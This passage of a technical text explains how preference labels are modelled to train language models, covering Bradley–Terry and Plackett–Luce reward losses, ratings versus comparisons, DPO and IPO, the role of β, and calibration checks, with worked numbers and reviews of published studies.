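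Shuffling all the pairs into one dataset caused the network to overfit in a single pass. With nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the network would train on the same text eight times. Ouyang and colleagues instead processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses. This saved computation, because the network processed each answer once per update instead of once per pair, and it considerably improved accuracy on held-out data. Lambert adds that averaging stops prompts with more answers from dominating the loss.

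The resulting reward model predicted the choices of contractors in its training group 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other contractors 69.6% of the time. Two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This agreement rate alone can't establish whether the model had reached the highest possible accuracy. If contractors split 84 to 16 on every pair, two of them would agree about 73% of the time, and always predicting the majority choice would be right 84% of the time. If they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, two of them would still agree about 73% of the time, but no predictor could be right more often than that.

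The alternative to splitting is the Plackett–Luce model, which gives a probability to the whole ranking. It applies Luce's choice rule repeatedly, choosing the best answer from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

P(A, then B, then C) = w_A/(w_A + w_B + w_C) × w_B/(w_B + w_C)

With strengths of 3, 1 and 0.5, this is 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.444. The product of the three Bradley–Terry probabilities is slightly lower, at 0.429. The products for the six possible rankings add up to 6/7, because the other 1/7 is the probability of a cycle, which a ranking can't contain.

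Both methods still estimate the same scores. In the alarm example, the order in which all the alarms go off follows the Plackett–Luce model, and the order of any two alarms follows the Bradley–Terry model.

Splitting a ranking into pairs exaggerates the amount of evidence. If the answers are about equally good and Plackett–Luce holds, the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine carry as much information as about 11 independent comparisons, and the 6 pairs from a ranking of four carry as much as 3.6. To reach the same precision as Plackett–Luce, splitting then needs 14% more rankings of nine or 6% more rankings of four. This is a modest amount of extra data in exchange for using the ordinary pairwise loss. Averaging within a prompt overcorrects, since it gives both rankings the same total weight although the longer one contains three times as much information.

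### Learning from answers compared once

Suppose judges compare two answers to each of 400 prompts. In every pair, one answer gets to the point and the other opens with a long preamble, and judges choose the direct answer 300 times. Fitting a separate score to each of the 800 answers would be useless because each answer appears in only one comparison. A regression with one variable, for directness, uses all 400 comparisons to estimate its effect as ln 3 = 1.10, with a standard error of 0.12, and can score answers to new prompts.

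A neural network does the same with many features, which it learns during training. Because similar answers have similar internal states, training on a label for one pair also changes the rewards the network assigns to similar answers that no judge has seen.

This sharing also spreads mistakes. If judges often choose longer answers, the network may reward length even where it adds nothing. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies reward models that rely on such surface cues, which predict the chosen answer in the training data. It proposes estimating how each training pair affects performance on test cases designed to expose the bias, then reweighting the pairs and retraining the model with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

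Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, asked whether theory supports using the model this way. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 as *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N ln N comparisons, but a typical preference dataset has only N/2. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the reward as an unknown function of an embedding, a fixed list of numbers representing a prompt and its answer. They prove that a suitable neural network's reward differences converge to the true ones as the number of labels grows.

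The proof requires the true reward to vary smoothly with the embedding, and the fitted network to come close to the lowest possible loss. It also requires that few comparisons be extremely lopsided, because a tiny error in a probability near 0 or 1 becomes a large error in the reward difference.

The guarantee is very weak at practical sizes. Apart from logarithmic factors and constants, the bound on the prediction error shrinks in proportion to

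n^(−a/(a+d))

where n is the number of labels, d is the length of the embedding, and a is larger when the reward function is smoother and lopsided pairs are rarer. With a = 4 and d = 1,000, halving this term would take about 10⁷⁵ times as many labels. The theorem shows that the method is sound in the limit. Its success with tens of thousands of labels probably depends on something the theorem doesn't use, such as a language model's embedding already separating good answers from bad ones along a few directions.

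### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model needs to rank answers correctly but doesn't need accurate probabilities. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Changing the rewards from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 100 doesn't affect which answer is kept, and neither does any other change that preserves their order.

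The order of the rewards is enough for best-of-N sampling, but some other uses also depend on their sizes. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 on one scale, and 1, 2 and 100 on another. A policy that always produces the middle answer has an average reward of 2 on both scales. A policy that produces the best and worst answers equally often also averages 2 on the first scale, but 50.5 on the second. Maximising average reward would therefore strongly favour this policy on the second scale but not on the first. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) evaluates a learned reward by the performance of a greedy policy trained on it, which is closer to the case where order is enough.

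If the reward only needs to rank answers, a simpler method works. Sun and colleagues split up each pair, label the chosen answer 1 and the rejected answer 0, and train an ordinary classifier on the individual answers. They use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. The classifier's probability estimates how often an answer beats a random opponent, rather than a particular one as in Bradley–Terry. The method can use any standard classifier, including those based on decision trees.

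They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs covering six language models, two datasets, 5,000 to 40,000 labels, and label error rates from about 5% to 38%. In the main comparison, each reward model picked the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally did better and lost less performance as labels became noisier, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

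These labels came from an existing reward model, with errors added, rather than from people. The same model also supplied the final scores. The added errors followed the logistic curve exactly, so the classifiers' advantage can't have come from judges violating the Bradley–Terry model. The experiments used small networks and decision trees on fixed embeddings, so they don't show whether a classifier would do better when a whole language model is trained on human labels.

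In the same experiments, comparing answers to different prompts worked better than comparing answers to the same prompt. A model's answers to one prompt are often similar in quality, so judges make more errors when comparing them. In one calculation, a judge picks the better of two such answers 67.5% of the time, rising to 77.8% if the spread in quality doubles. Mixing prompts increases the spread, and it helped most when answers to the same prompt were alike. But the judges were simulated and had a score for every answer. A person asked whether a good poem beats a good tax calculation may have no stable opinion, and their choice may depend on which prompt they find more interesting.

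### Ratings against comparisons

Regression on ratings is the most direct alternative to the pairwise loss. Annotators rate each answer, and training minimises the squared difference between the reward and the rating. The two approaches were hard to compare fairly because they need different labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of label for the same answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale, then chose the better of two answers and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not call a tie.

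Comparisons provided some detail that the ratings lacked. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues removed pairs on which annotators disagreed too much or had no overall preference, leaving 6,766 in the training set.

They trained models with 70 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The scores are average percentages correct over four categories:

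| Training objective | From scratch | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry scaled by strength of preference | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Each score has a standard error of about half a point, so the test can't distinguish regression (93.0) from the scaled loss (92.7). Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. Training first on ratings and then on comparisons gave the best result in the table, and further adjusting the network's weights raised it to 94.1. These were leading scores in October 2024 and are now of historical interest.

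Ratings let a developer filter out answers below a fixed score, a practical advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. The regression model's outputs usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best pairwise model's rewards on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and no value had a fixed meaning.

### Margins and ordered grades

There are several ways to use a label such as "much better". The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, subtracts a number m from Δ, giving −ln σ(Δ − m). Wang and colleagues' scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which is equivalent to counting the label m times. A third method treats the label as a probability, for example training on "much better" as if 95% of judges had chosen that answer. They affect training differently, as the pull on Δ from one such label shows:

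| | Pull at Δ = 0.8 | Pull at Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.310 | 0.018 |
| Margin, m = 3 | 0.900 | 0.269 |
| Scaled, m = 3 | 0.930 | 0.054 |
| Soft label of 95% | 0.260 | −0.032 |

Training with a margin keeps widening the reward gap Δ between the two answers long after the plain loss has almost stopped doing so. Training with the soft label moves the gap toward Δ = 2.94 and narrows it if it grows larger. With a margin, σ(Δ) is no longer the model's estimate of how often judges choose the preferred answer.

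Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose these numbers by hand, without a model of how people assign grades. They instead use ordinal regression, which learns thresholds that divide the scale of reward differences into grades. Suppose there are four grades, with thresholds at −2, 0 and 2. If the reward difference Δ is 0.8, the probability of "much better" is 1 − σ(2 − 0.8) = 0.23, and that of "slightly better" is 0.46. These sum to 0.69, the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability, so the model adds detail without changing the prediction of which answer wins. The thresholds need a penalty because otherwise they and the rewards can grow without limit.

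The evidence for ordinal regression is mixed. Afsharrad and colleagues tested three language models with two training datasets and two benchmarks, or twelve combinations in all. Their preferred version, with symmetric thresholds, had the highest overall score in seven. It beat the margin loss by about 2 points on average, but its lead over the best of the three older methods in each combination averaged only 0.2 points. The second comparison favors the older methods, because it picks the best of them after the results are known. Still, a developer who tries all three older methods would gain little by switching to ordinal regression.

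They also report that the average size of the reward model's errors fell by 87% relative to plain Bradley–Terry. This figure is hard to interpret, because halving every reward would halve every error without correcting any. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, fell by 35%. The ordinal model also predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of held-out pairs, compared with at most 16.1% when they added thresholds to the older models after training.

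*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability distribution over possible ratings. The probability of choosing answer A over answer B is the probability that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. A distribution with two peaks can represent an answer that some judges love and others dislike, which a single reward can't. The method's highest overall score on four benchmarks was 74.2, against 68.6 for a Bradley–Terry model of similar size. The two started from different language models, so the gap can't be attributed to the objective alone. The Bradley–Terry model scored higher on two of the four benchmarks, by 68.3 to 63.9 and by 66.7 to 66.1.

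Combining objectives has somewhat better support. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts two output layers on one network. One learns from comparisons, and the other predicts separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The network was tested on prompts unlike the training data, where reward models are more likely to favour bad answers. It led to better answers than the alternatives, even when only the comparison layer supplied the reward. Training two separate networks and averaging their rewards worked less well, and in one test it did worse than comparisons alone. The benefit therefore seems to come from what the shared network learns. However, a larger reward model assessed the answers, and people might not have agreed with it.

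### Reward models that write a judgement first

A language model can also serve as a generative reward model, which writes a critique of both answers and then picks the better one. The critique gives developers a stated reason for each choice, but it may not reflect what actually determined the choice.

Early results were poor. Wang and colleagues trained such a model on annotators' written justifications, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench. Training the same model to output only the verdict raised the score to 90.0, still below every pairwise model in their comparison. They suspected that the task was harder, and cautioned that the training set was small and its justifications had no fixed structure. Writing critiques also takes more computation, since a critique can take hundreds of tokens while a scalar reward takes about as much computation as one token.

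Later developers often trained generative models by rewarding correct verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticises the assumption that this also teaches good reasoning. With only two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever critique came before it. *EnGRICH* (2026) addresses this by using human critiques to train a second model, which is needed only during training. This model checks the substance of each critique and can also assess examples that have only a verdict. The paper reports consistent improvements on seven benchmarks.

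A model that compares answers in pairs is less convenient than one that gives each answer a scalar reward. Ten answers require ten rewards but up to 45 pairwise comparisons, which may form cycles. Putting the answers on a single scale then requires another step, such as fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons.

Scalar models trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss remain the usual choice in 2026. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August, calls this loss the most common objective for reward models, and Lambert says the same. Generative reward models are an active area of research. When labels include grades, developers can use margins or ordinal losses. For mathematics and other problems with checkable answers, they can train an outcome reward model on whether each solution is correct. This is logistic regression with one outcome per solution, so it is closer to Cox's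 original trials than to paired comparisons. Direct preference optimisation keeps the pairwise loss but applies it to the policy, without a separate reward model.

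## Using the fitted preferences to train a policy

When a developer trains the policy, π, to produce answers with high rewards, both the sign and the size of a reward difference matter, because the size determines how far the policy moves.

### The usual objective and its solution

If the developer maximised expected reward alone, the best policy would always give the answer with the highest reward, even if the reward model had overrated it. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, π_ref, which is normally the model as it stood before this training. For one prompt x, the objective is

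Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where both sums run over all possible answers y. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of diverging. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

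To find the best policy, write r as β ln exp(r/β) and combine the two sums:

objective = −β Σ π(y|x) ln( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) )

The expression under π(y|x) is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), turns it into one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is then −β times the divergence of π from π*, plus β ln Z(x). The last term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and normalised.

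This formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write, so developers usually approximate π* by reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers and the reward model scores them. After subtracting β ln(π/π_ref) from each score, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

### What β does to a 75% preference

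Z(x) cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

If 75% of judges choose A, the reward difference is ln 3, and training multiplies the odds of A over B by 3^(1/β). This factor is 3 at β = 1 and 3¹⁰, or 59,049, at β = 0.1. The table starts from a reference policy that is equally likely to write A and B, and uses the four values of β that Rafailov and colleagues tried in one of their experiments.

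| β | Odds multiplied by, for a 55% preference | Share of A | Odds multiplied by, for a 75% preference | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.04 | 51.0% | 1.25 | 55.5% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 55.0% | 3 | 75.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88.2% | 59,049 | 99.998% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98.2% | 3.5 billion | nearly 100% |

The policy reproduces the judges' proportions only at β = 1, and only because the reference policy was evenly split. The objective has no term for matching them. With a reward of ln 3 for A and 0 for B, a policy that writes A 75% of the time scores 0.69 on the objective at β = 1, and one that always writes A scores 0.41. At β = 0.1 the scores are 0.81 and 1.03, so always writing A now scores higher than matching the judges.

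Developers often want the policy to favor the preferred response this strongly. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A language model should know about it, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Developers may not want this if a quarter of the judges prefer B because it suits them better, since at β = 0.1 the policy will almost never write B.

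The reference policy can still outweigh the judges' preferences. The probability of a long answer is a product over all its tokens, so the probabilities of two answers can easily differ by a factor of a million. If B is a million times as likely as A under the reference policy, it is still 17 times as likely after training at β = 0.1.

A low β also magnifies errors in the rewards. With fifteen choices out of twenty, the standard error of the log-odds was 0.52. Overestimating the reward difference by that amount multiplies the policy's odds by a further exp(5.2), or about 180, at β = 0.1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β that suits one reward model may be wrong for another. Adding a constant c(x) to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the policy, because it multiplies Z(x) and each term by the same factor.

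### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β ln( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both contain the same β ln Z(x), so the term that nobody could compute disappears:

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ( β ln( π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β ln( π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

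Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the optimal policy π* with the policy being trained, π, and scores each answer as β ln(π/π_ref). It then minimises −ln σ(chosen score − rejected score), which is still logistic regression on preference labels. DPO needs no separate reward model and no fresh answers from the policy during training.

For example, suppose β = 0.1 and one pair has log-ratios of +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy to write the chosen answer and 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The score difference is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, so the predicted probability of the judge's choice is σ(0.3) = 0.574 and the loss is −ln 0.574 = 0.554. At the start of training, both log-ratios were 0, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693. For the predicted probability to reach 75%, the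 gap between the log-ratios would have to grow from 3 to about 11, which is again a factor of 59,049 between the two likelihood ratios.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss as any other pair with a gap of 3, even though both answers have become less likely and the lost probability has gone to answers that no judge compared. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that this can happen. They also stress that DPO's prediction concerns the change from the reference policy. If the reference policy was 100 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one, a gap of 3 leaves the trained policy still about 5 times as likely to write the rejected answer.

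DPO also keeps the odds product rule, which requires the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A to add up to zero for any three answers A, B and C. In the earlier example of the car and the two buses, they add up to ln 19, or 2.94. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network cannot remove this kind of error, because every policy implies one score per answer.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one experiment the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the labels and the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum in theory, so the result mainly shows how far PPO fell short of it. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about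 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time.

### The objection from unanimous labels

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider the case where every label on a pair favours the same answer. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry difference is then infinite, as it is for an item that never loses. It remains infinite when divided by β, so the optimal policy never produces the rejected answer, whatever β is. The penalty meant to keep the policy near its reference therefore has no effect on that pair.

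The labels for a pair can all agree even when judges disagree. If 80% of judges prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time. Preference datasets typically have only one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous.

To illustrate the problem, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a policy over three possible answers on three labels: A over B, B over C and A over C. DPO learned to always choose A at every value of β they tried. These small experiments confirm the algebra but involve no language model. A language model can't set the gap for each pair independently, because a change that helps with one pair affects many others, including some where judges chose the other way. The objection is therefore strongest for a network that is large enough to memorise its training pairs or that sees them many times.

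They trace the problem to the use of log-odds. Raising the chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31 to the log-odds, while going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning itself, minus the same divergence penalty. For a labelled pair, write h for the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss is

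(h − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1 the target for h is 5. The pair with log-ratios of +2 and −1 has h = 3 and a loss of 4, and training widens the gap. At h = 7 the loss is also 4, but training now narrows the gap, which DPO never does for a pair whose labels all agree. When labels on a pair conflict, some pull h towards 5 and others towards −5, and it settles in between. With only two possible answers and β = 0.1, the two methods lead to these gaps:

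| Judges choosing A | DPO: gap | DPO: odds multiplied by | IPO: gap | IPO: odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 59,049 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 4.9 | 134 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 5.0 | 148 |

The same β constrains the policy much more tightly under IPO, so a fair comparison has to tune it separately for each method. IPO also has a drawback when each pair has a single label, because it sets the same target of 5 for narrow and overwhelming preferences and relies on the network to average over similar pairs.

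Another example in the paper is less convincing. Of its four answers, the last beats each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beats the second 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 IPO picks the last answer and DPO picks the first. But when every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by their total wins. The last answer would win 2.25 of every three comparisons on average and the first 1.49, so DPO should also pick the last. The reported result presumably comes from uneven sampling or from training that had not converged.

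### Keeping the gap finite

The simplest fix is to stop training early. The gap becomes infinite only if training continues indefinitely, and a run that stops when h is 3 has multiplied the odds by only about 20. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that developers usually run DPO for only a few passes through the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends IPO when labels are noisy or when training needs several passes, because DPO tends to get worse after the first. Early stopping works, but the learning rate and the number of steps then partly determine how far the policy moves from the reference model, which β was meant to control.

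Developers can also soften the labels. With the 95% soft label from the earlier comparison of losses, the best score difference is ln 19 instead of infinity. This restores a little of β's influence, but at β = 0.1 the odds can still grow by a factor of 19¹⁰, about 6 trillion. Developers therefore also need a larger β or early stopping to keep the policy near its reference.

The remaining option is to use an explicit reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard reinforcement learning suffers less from unanimous labels because developers regularise the reward model. This keeps its reward differences finite, so the penalty can keep the policy close to the reference policy during training. The protection comes from how reward models are trained rather than from the objective, since standard reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation have the same optimal policy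 whenever the best-fitting rewards are finite. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes reward-aware preference optimisation, which combines the two approaches by fitting the policy's log-ratios to the differences between explicit rewards.

The claim that the two optima are equal also assumes that the policy can take any form. A real network can't, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines what DPO loses as a result. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which DPO never leaves the reference policy while reinforcement learning on the true reward finds the best policy available. It also constructs one in which a flexible reward model overfits and DPO does better, so theory alone doesn't favour either method.

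### How the methods compare in practice

IPO and DPO perform about equally well when both are tuned, which suggests that unlimited gaps are not a serious problem in ordinary training. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) compared eight methods after tuning β and the learning rate for each. When a 3-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts, its summaries were preferred to the dataset's own in 91.2% of 500 comparisons after DPO training and 91.4% after IPO training. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so the difference is well within sampling error.

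They found a clearer divide between losses that depend on the difference between two answers, as DPO's and IPO's do, and losses that score each answer separately. In instruction-following tests with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, all four methods of the first kind beat all four of the second. They argue that separate scoring uses some of the network's capacity to raise or lower every answer to a prompt together, which doesn't improve the ranking. Sun and colleagues had found the opposite for reward models, but with simulated labels and much smaller networks.

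Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each, and tested it on school mathematics problems. The alternatives included IPO and conservative DPO, which softens the labels. None was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of tests. The experiment could have missed real differences, because DPO's accuracy varied by 2.3 points from run to run, and even the highest-scoring alternative's lead of 4.1 points was not significant.

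The ranking of IPO and DPO also changed with model size. In Li's main comparison, IPO scored higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters (52.2% to 49.1%) but lower at 7 billion (81.4% to 83.9%). A form of reinforcement learning gained the most at the smaller size, reaching 58.0%. Every method with a β parameter used β = 0.1, and the preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the problems. Judges' mistakes and differences of taste, which make a unanimous label misleading, played no part. The results give developers little reason to switch from DPO to IPO by default, but they don't test the objection in long training on noisy human labels, where it should matter most.

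### When the order of rewards is enough

Infinite reward differences do no harm if a developer uses only the order of the rewards, as in best-of-N sampling. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write A, B or C:

| Rewards of A, B and C | Best of four samples: A, B, C | Trained policy at β = 1: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 80%, 19%, 1% | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 1.1, 1, 0 | 80%, 19%, 1% | 45%, 40%, 15% |

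Shrinking A's lead over B makes no difference to best-of-N but changes the trained policy a lot. Best-of-N also can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and it requires the model to write N answers to every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used the method as a baseline, and in their dialogue experiment it stopped improving at around 128 answers per prompt. DPO did about as well or better with a single answer.

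Predicting which of two answers a judge will choose also requires only the order of their scores. Wills and colleagues show that achieving the best possible accuracy requires the right sign for each score difference, whereas minimising the logistic loss requires the exact log-odds. A low loss guarantees good accuracy, but only loosely. If the average loss is 0.01 above its minimum, their bound allows accuracy to be up to 14 percentage points below the best possible.

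The result of training with a divergence penalty depends on the size of the rewards, as do average rewards and the results of applying fixed cut-offs. Using the same penalty weight β for every prompt also assumes that equal reward differences justify equal changes in the policy. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, training would discourage the spelling error about as strongly as the dangerous medical advice.

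## Checking the predicted probabilities against the choices

At β = 0.1, training raises the odds implied by a reward difference to the tenth power, so it matters whether those odds match judges' choices. The usual check is to set some labels aside before fitting and compare the model's predictions with them. These labels should come from new prompts and preferably from new judges, because a network can learn the habits of the people who labelled its training data. InstructGPT's reward model was about three percentage points less accurate at predicting the choices of contractors outside its training group.

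### Accuracy and log loss

Accuracy is the share of held-out labels for which the chosen answer has the higher reward. Disagreement among judges limits how high it can go. If judges split 75 to 25 on every pair, the highest accuracy a model can expect is 75%, which it gets by always picking the majority's choice. An accuracy of 73% would then be close to the limit, but it would be mediocre if judges were unanimous.

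Asking people the same question twice gives a rough upper limit on how accurately a model can predict their choices. In an experiment from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

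As with InstructGPT's contractors, the agreement rate alone only narrows the ceiling on accuracy to a range. The ceiling is 80% if every pair splits 80 to 20, and 68% if people are certain about some pairs and guess on the rest. Any other mixture of clear and doubtful pairs gives a ceiling between these two. The agreement rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true range is wider.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on the "much better" pairs. This raises the highest accuracy a model can reach, but the resulting accuracy applies only to clear preferences.

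Accuracy also ignores how confident the predictions are. Log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual choice), takes confidence into account. For pairs that split 75 to 25, it behaves as follows:

| Predicted probability of the majority's choice | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 75% | 0.612 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.562 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.655 |
| 99% | 75% | 1.159 |

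The last four models rank every pair correctly, but the one that predicts 99% has a much higher loss than always predicting 50%. The lowest possible loss here is 0.562, and it would be zero if judges never disagreed. A loss of 0.60 could therefore come from a nearly perfect model when judges are divided or a poor model when they are unanimous.

### Calibration

To check calibration, an analyst groups held-out pairs by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each group with the observed frequency. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each group.

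The order in which the data list the two answers can spoil this calculation. If the chosen answer always comes first, the observed frequency is 100% in every group, whatever the model predicts. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by counting each pair twice, once in each order. We can get the same result by always taking the probability of the higher-scoring answer, as in this invented example with 1,000 pairs:

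| Pairs | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Prediction after halving the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 55% | 53% | 52.5% |
| 300 | 70% | 62% | 60.4% |
| 300 | 90% | 75% | 75.0% |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 15 = 7.7 points. The model is overconfident, and halving every reward reduces the error to about 0.7 points without changing the order of any two answers. In practice, the analyst estimates the scaling factor by fitting a logistic regression to one set of held-out labels, with the reward difference as the only variable, and checks it on another set.

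*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on ordinary conversations with users and rescales its outputs in a similar way. It fits a two-parameter logistic curve to half of the RM-Bench Normal benchmark. The calibration error on the other half was below 3%.

This figure is less informative about judges than it looks, because the benchmark specifies in advance which answer is better. Suppose judges split 75 to 25 on every pair and the benchmark counts the majority's choice as correct. A reward model that gives the majority's choice a 75% probability on every pair matches the judges exactly, but because it is right about every pair, its calibration error on the benchmark is 25 points. Measuring calibration to human choices requires held-out human labels, including the ones that go against the majority.

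Small samples also produce calibration errors by chance. In a group of 100 pairs with a true frequency of 75%, the observed frequency typically differs from that by 3 or 4 percentage points. A useless model can also have no calibration error, as happens when it predicts 50% for every pair and we count each pair in both orders.

A model can look well calibrated on average because its errors cancel. If it predicts 70% for two equally common kinds of pair, and the true frequencies are 60% and 80%, its predictions look perfectly calibrated when the two are combined. *CHARM* (2025) looks for such errors by comparing the win rates implied by a reward model's scores with those implied by Chatbot Arena ratings. It finds that reward models overvalue the answers of some language models, and that correcting the scores for two models also helps with others. The same approach works for other groups, such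 as long answers or coding prompts. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends the check from pairs to rankings, comparing the predicted probability of each order with how often it occurs.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

None of these checks directly tests whether the probabilities for different pairs fit together as the Bradley–Terry model requires. Suppose judges choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. Three conditions of increasing strictness apply to A over C:

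| Condition | Required share for A over C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 75% (the larger of the other two shares) |
| Odds product rule | Exactly 90% |

If the true share is 80%, both kinds of stochastic transitivity hold but the product rule fails. Like the Bradley–Terry model, the simplest version of Thurstone's model implies strong stochastic transitivity, so replacing the logistic curve with the normal one won't accommodate violations of that condition.

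A Bradley–Terry fit can rank items in the wrong order even under weak stochastic transitivity, which guarantees that majority preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose judges choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time and B over C 95% of the time. The majority prefers A to both alternatives. But if judges compare every pair equally often, B wins an average of 1.40 of its two comparisons and A wins 1.10, so the fit ranks B first. Strong stochastic transitivity rules out such cases. The earlier example with a car and two buses also satisfies the weak condition but not the strong one.

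We test the product rule by adding the log-odds of A over B to those of B over C and subtracting the log-odds of A over C. The result should be zero. With shares of 75%, 75% and 80%, the result is ln 9 − ln 4 = 0.81. If each share comes from 20 labels, the standard error is 0.92, so the discrepancy could easily be chance. With 200 labels per pair, the standard error falls to 0.29 and the discrepancy is 2.8 standard errors.

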